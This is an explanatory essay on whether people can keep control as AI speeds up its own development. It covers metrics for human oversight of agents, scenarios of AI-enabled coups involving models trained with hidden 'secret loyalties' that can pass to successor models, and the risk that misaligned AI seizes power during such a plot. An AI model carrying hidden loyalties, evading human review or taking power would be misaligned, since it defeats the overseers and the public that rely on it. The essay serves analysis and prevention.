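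Anthropic's September measures are meant to let outsiders follow this change. One is the share of AI research and development that AI performs. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the worry behind this measure as a shift from AI that collaborates to AI that leads by making consequential choices, such as where research should go next. Anthropic's 26% figure uses a weaker definition of leading, under which Claude can lead a task that a person set. The figure is therefore a better measure of how much of the execution people have handed over than of who sets the direction.

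Another measure covers how well people can oversee and intervene in what AI agents do on Anthropic's systems. This is hard to capture in one number, because an agent may pass parts of its job to dozens of others. The result also depends on what counts as oversight. A company can record every action its agents take without anyone reading the records, and a person who reads them the next morning can't stop what happened overnight. A useful figure would count the actions someone could have stopped separately from those someone could only have reviewed afterward.

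The remaining measure is how the company divides its computing power, which Wheatley quotes Anthropic as calling "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An outsider can check chips against purchase records and electricity bills, but has to take much of the rest on trust. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most of what the public knows about AI and its risks has come from AI companies. Donations fund METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. This arrangement makes METR more independent than a paid auditor, but it still could not publish most of its best evidence about Anthropic.

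### Why people might keep their grip

Much of the world can't speed up along with AI. According to The Next Web, Anthropic pointed out that even with recursive self-improvement, it would still take decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use, elections couldn't be held earlier than the constitution allows, and strangers couldn't become old friends in a weekend. These bottlenecks would limit how quickly most people felt the change.

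Chips and electricity are bottlenecks too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to reach power limits after growing about another 10,000-fold. They also expect that people will have to help build the first capable robots, so factories would speed up gradually at first. During that period, whoever controls the power stations and chip factories can slow the research that depends on them. The period might be short, because robots that can build robots could eventually double industrial output every few years or even months.

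AI could also help people deliberate, and it is already useful for checking research. Anthropic reported that models' success rate on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun a published paper's code and reproduce its results, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for AI forecasters whose records anyone can inspect, and for AI advisers that can discuss a question for as long as a politician wants. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months.

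Their most useful suggestion for a slowdown is that two rivals could each send an AI delegate to negotiate with access to confidential information. The delegates would output only the agreed deal, then forget everything else. An AI inspector could similarly read a rival's training records and report only whether the rival had kept to a limit, which would remove one of the main objections to inspections, that they expose secrets.

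But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and each would suspect a model the other had trained. Good advice also helps only if people use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials already choose advisers partly for loyalty and ideology, and that American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs can't easily use the best models. Even a perfect adviser speeds up only the fact-finding part of a decision. People who want different things still have to reach an agreement, as with AI-assisted lawmaking.

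Whether people are keeping control is partly something one can observe, and companies could collect most of the evidence now.

| What to observe | If people are losing control | If people are keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Research directions | People approve almost everything AI proposes | People still change many proposals, and later results show they were right to |
| Errors planted in agents' work as a test | Reviewers miss more of them each year | Reviewers who use AI find as many as before |
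| AI progress on a fixed stock of chips | It keeps accelerating | It slows until new chips arrive |
| A week's work without AI | Staff can't continue | Staff continue, but slowly |
| Serious mistakes by agents | People discover them after they have spread | People stop them in time |

The approval rate means little without the planted errors, since reviewers may approve everything because the AI is always right or because they have stopped reading. The public evidence so far is mixed. At Google DeepMind, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes in October 2026, which suggests firm human control, but the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic suggests that this control may not last long.

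### What can wait for AI's help

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that there may be little point in working on some problems now, since people could ask superintelligence to solve them later if it turns out to be safe. Searching for new drugs by hand today will add little if AI is about to do it much faster, and problems with nanotechnology will probably come late enough for AI to help. But they argue that other problems can't wait, for several reasons.

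Some dangers from AI may arrive before AI can help governments prevent them. For example, a model might be able to help design a biological weapon, or help a general seize a capital, years before any model can reliably advise a government on how to prevent either.

Other governance work needs long preparation. A treaty takes years to negotiate, and a minister who has never heard of an intelligence explosion can't learn enough about it quickly. The people in office when the explosion starts will probably still be in office when their decisions matter most, since political terms last for years.

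Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country thinks it has a 20% chance of building superintelligence first and controlling everything. It would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources, because the first fifth is worth far more to it than the last. Its rival has good reason to make the same deal. But once one of them has won, it gains nothing by sharing, so the deal is worthless unless it binds the winner. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible is very hard.

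They also suggest agreeing in advance on what marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Without an agreed mark, each step may seem too small to justify action. Anthropic's 26% is the share of tasks that Claude leads, not the share of labour it replaces, so it can't be compared directly with the 50% mark.

A stranger proposal of theirs is to start the explosion sooner so that it is slower at its peak. If researchers improve algorithms now, less room will remain for sudden gains later, when AI does the research. But they estimate that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people do. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold each year, two years of progress would still leave a gap of nearly 3,000-fold, so starting sooner would leave the world less time to prepare and make the peak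 only slightly slower.

### How a few people could take power and keep it

Even a dictator needs soldiers who will shoot and officials who will collect taxes, and they can refuse. Employees can refuse too. In 2023, OpenAI's staff overturned their board's decision to fire Sam Altman in five days because the company couldn't run without them. AI that does the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would remove this check on people at the top.

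Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group might exploit this. They concentrate on AI that surpasses the best human experts at things that matter for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, which summarises the report, the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy. The report identifies three things that would make one more likely:

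- **Singular loyalty.** An institution's AI workforce obeys its leader alone, so nobody below the leader can refuse an order.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone, in a way that is hard to detect.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people can use AI that is much better at seizing power than anything available to the rest of society.

Secret loyalties become more worrying when AI does most of the research, because a model that has one might pass it on to a successor it helps train. Exclusive access is also a risk. A company that withholds a dangerous model but keeps using it internally protects the public from misuse by outsiders, but gives its own staff a capability that nobody else has. Limiting release alone increases that advantage, while limits on internal use, such as a waiting period, reduce it.

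The plotters could subvert an existing army, build a private force of AI-controlled weapons, or win office legitimately and then use AI to dismantle the checks on it (Wiblin, 2025, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*). The last route might be the hardest to resist, because each step could look lawful.

Such a regime could last much longer than past ones. Human supporters change their minds, and rulers die and quarrel with their heirs. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a ruler could copy AI supporters unchanged, much as religions have preserved their scriptures for centuries. An AI police force could also interpret and enforce the regime's rules itself, whereas a scripture depends on people to do that.

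A coup of this kind needs AI that is capable enough to take over a country and obedient enough to hand it to the plotters. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* said that a successful coup would at least be a sign that alignment was working. But the commenter also thought an attempt would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, since the plotters would have to trust the AI and could hardly use people to control it. That risk ought to deter plotters who think clearly about it, but it won't deter those who are sure the model is loyal.

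MacAskill and Moorhouse want to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keep frontier AI available to many parties, so that no group gets far ahead of everyone who might resist it. This conflicts with much of the case for slowing down. Treaties are easier to enforce when there are few developers, and in the model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams meant more danger. A government could ease the conflict by letting several parties use and inspect the same few models, without encouraging each to train its own.

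Developers could also train models to refuse to help with extreme grabs for power, including legal ones. They would have to decide beforehand what a model should do if, for example, a president gives it an order that may violate the constitution, and how sure it must be before it refuses. A model that refuses too easily puts its developer above an elected government. Whoever writes these rules is in effect drafting part of a constitution, which again raises the question of who has standing to do so.

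### Choices that are hard to reverse

A parliament can repeal a bad tax, and a regulator can put a wrongly blocked model back on sale. Choices are hardest to reverse when they give somebody a reason to defend them and the power to do so. If a country builds an automated army that answers to one office, whoever holds that office can use the army to prevent reform. Machine enforcement would make a promise to share power credible, but MacAskill and Moorhouse mention treaties that machines would enforce indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret them.

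Property in space is a more distant example. The first country or company to claim the resources of the Solar System could turn a short technical lead into lasting dominance without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a temporary agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, so that people could first use superintelligence to work out fair rules. This is one of the few delays from which people now alive would lose almost nothing, because even a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light would take years to reach the closest stars.

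### Handing over and drifting

People might also give up control without a coup or anyone deciding that they should. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues on how people could hand influence to more competent AI systems a little at a time, each time voluntarily, until they had little left. Competition would pressure them to do this, because a firm that insisted on human judgment would lose business to one that didn't.

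Two countries could both end up letting AI set interest rates at their central banks. In one, parliament votes to try it for five years, publishes the terms and keeps a committee of economists who can take over again. In the other, the bank's staff first ask an AI for forecasts, then for recommendations, and after a few years stop preparing their own. The interest rates might be identical, but only in the first country did anyone decide to hand over the job, and parliament can reverse that decision. The second country may have no one left who knows how to set a rate.

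The same thing could happen inside an AI company. Suppose that every three months, managers cut the amount of agent work they review by a quarter, dropping work in which the agents have made no mistakes. After two years, they review 10% of what they used to. Each cut was reasonable given the evidence, but no manager decided that reviewing 10% was enough.

Deliberately handing control to AI may be no safer than drifting into dependence on it. A government could vote to put its army under AI command and then be unable to take it back, whereas people who have drifted can often reverse course while they still have the skills. Regular figures on how much research AI leads would make drift easier to notice. To find out whether people could still reverse it, a company would have to have its staff occasionally work without AI and accept the lost output.
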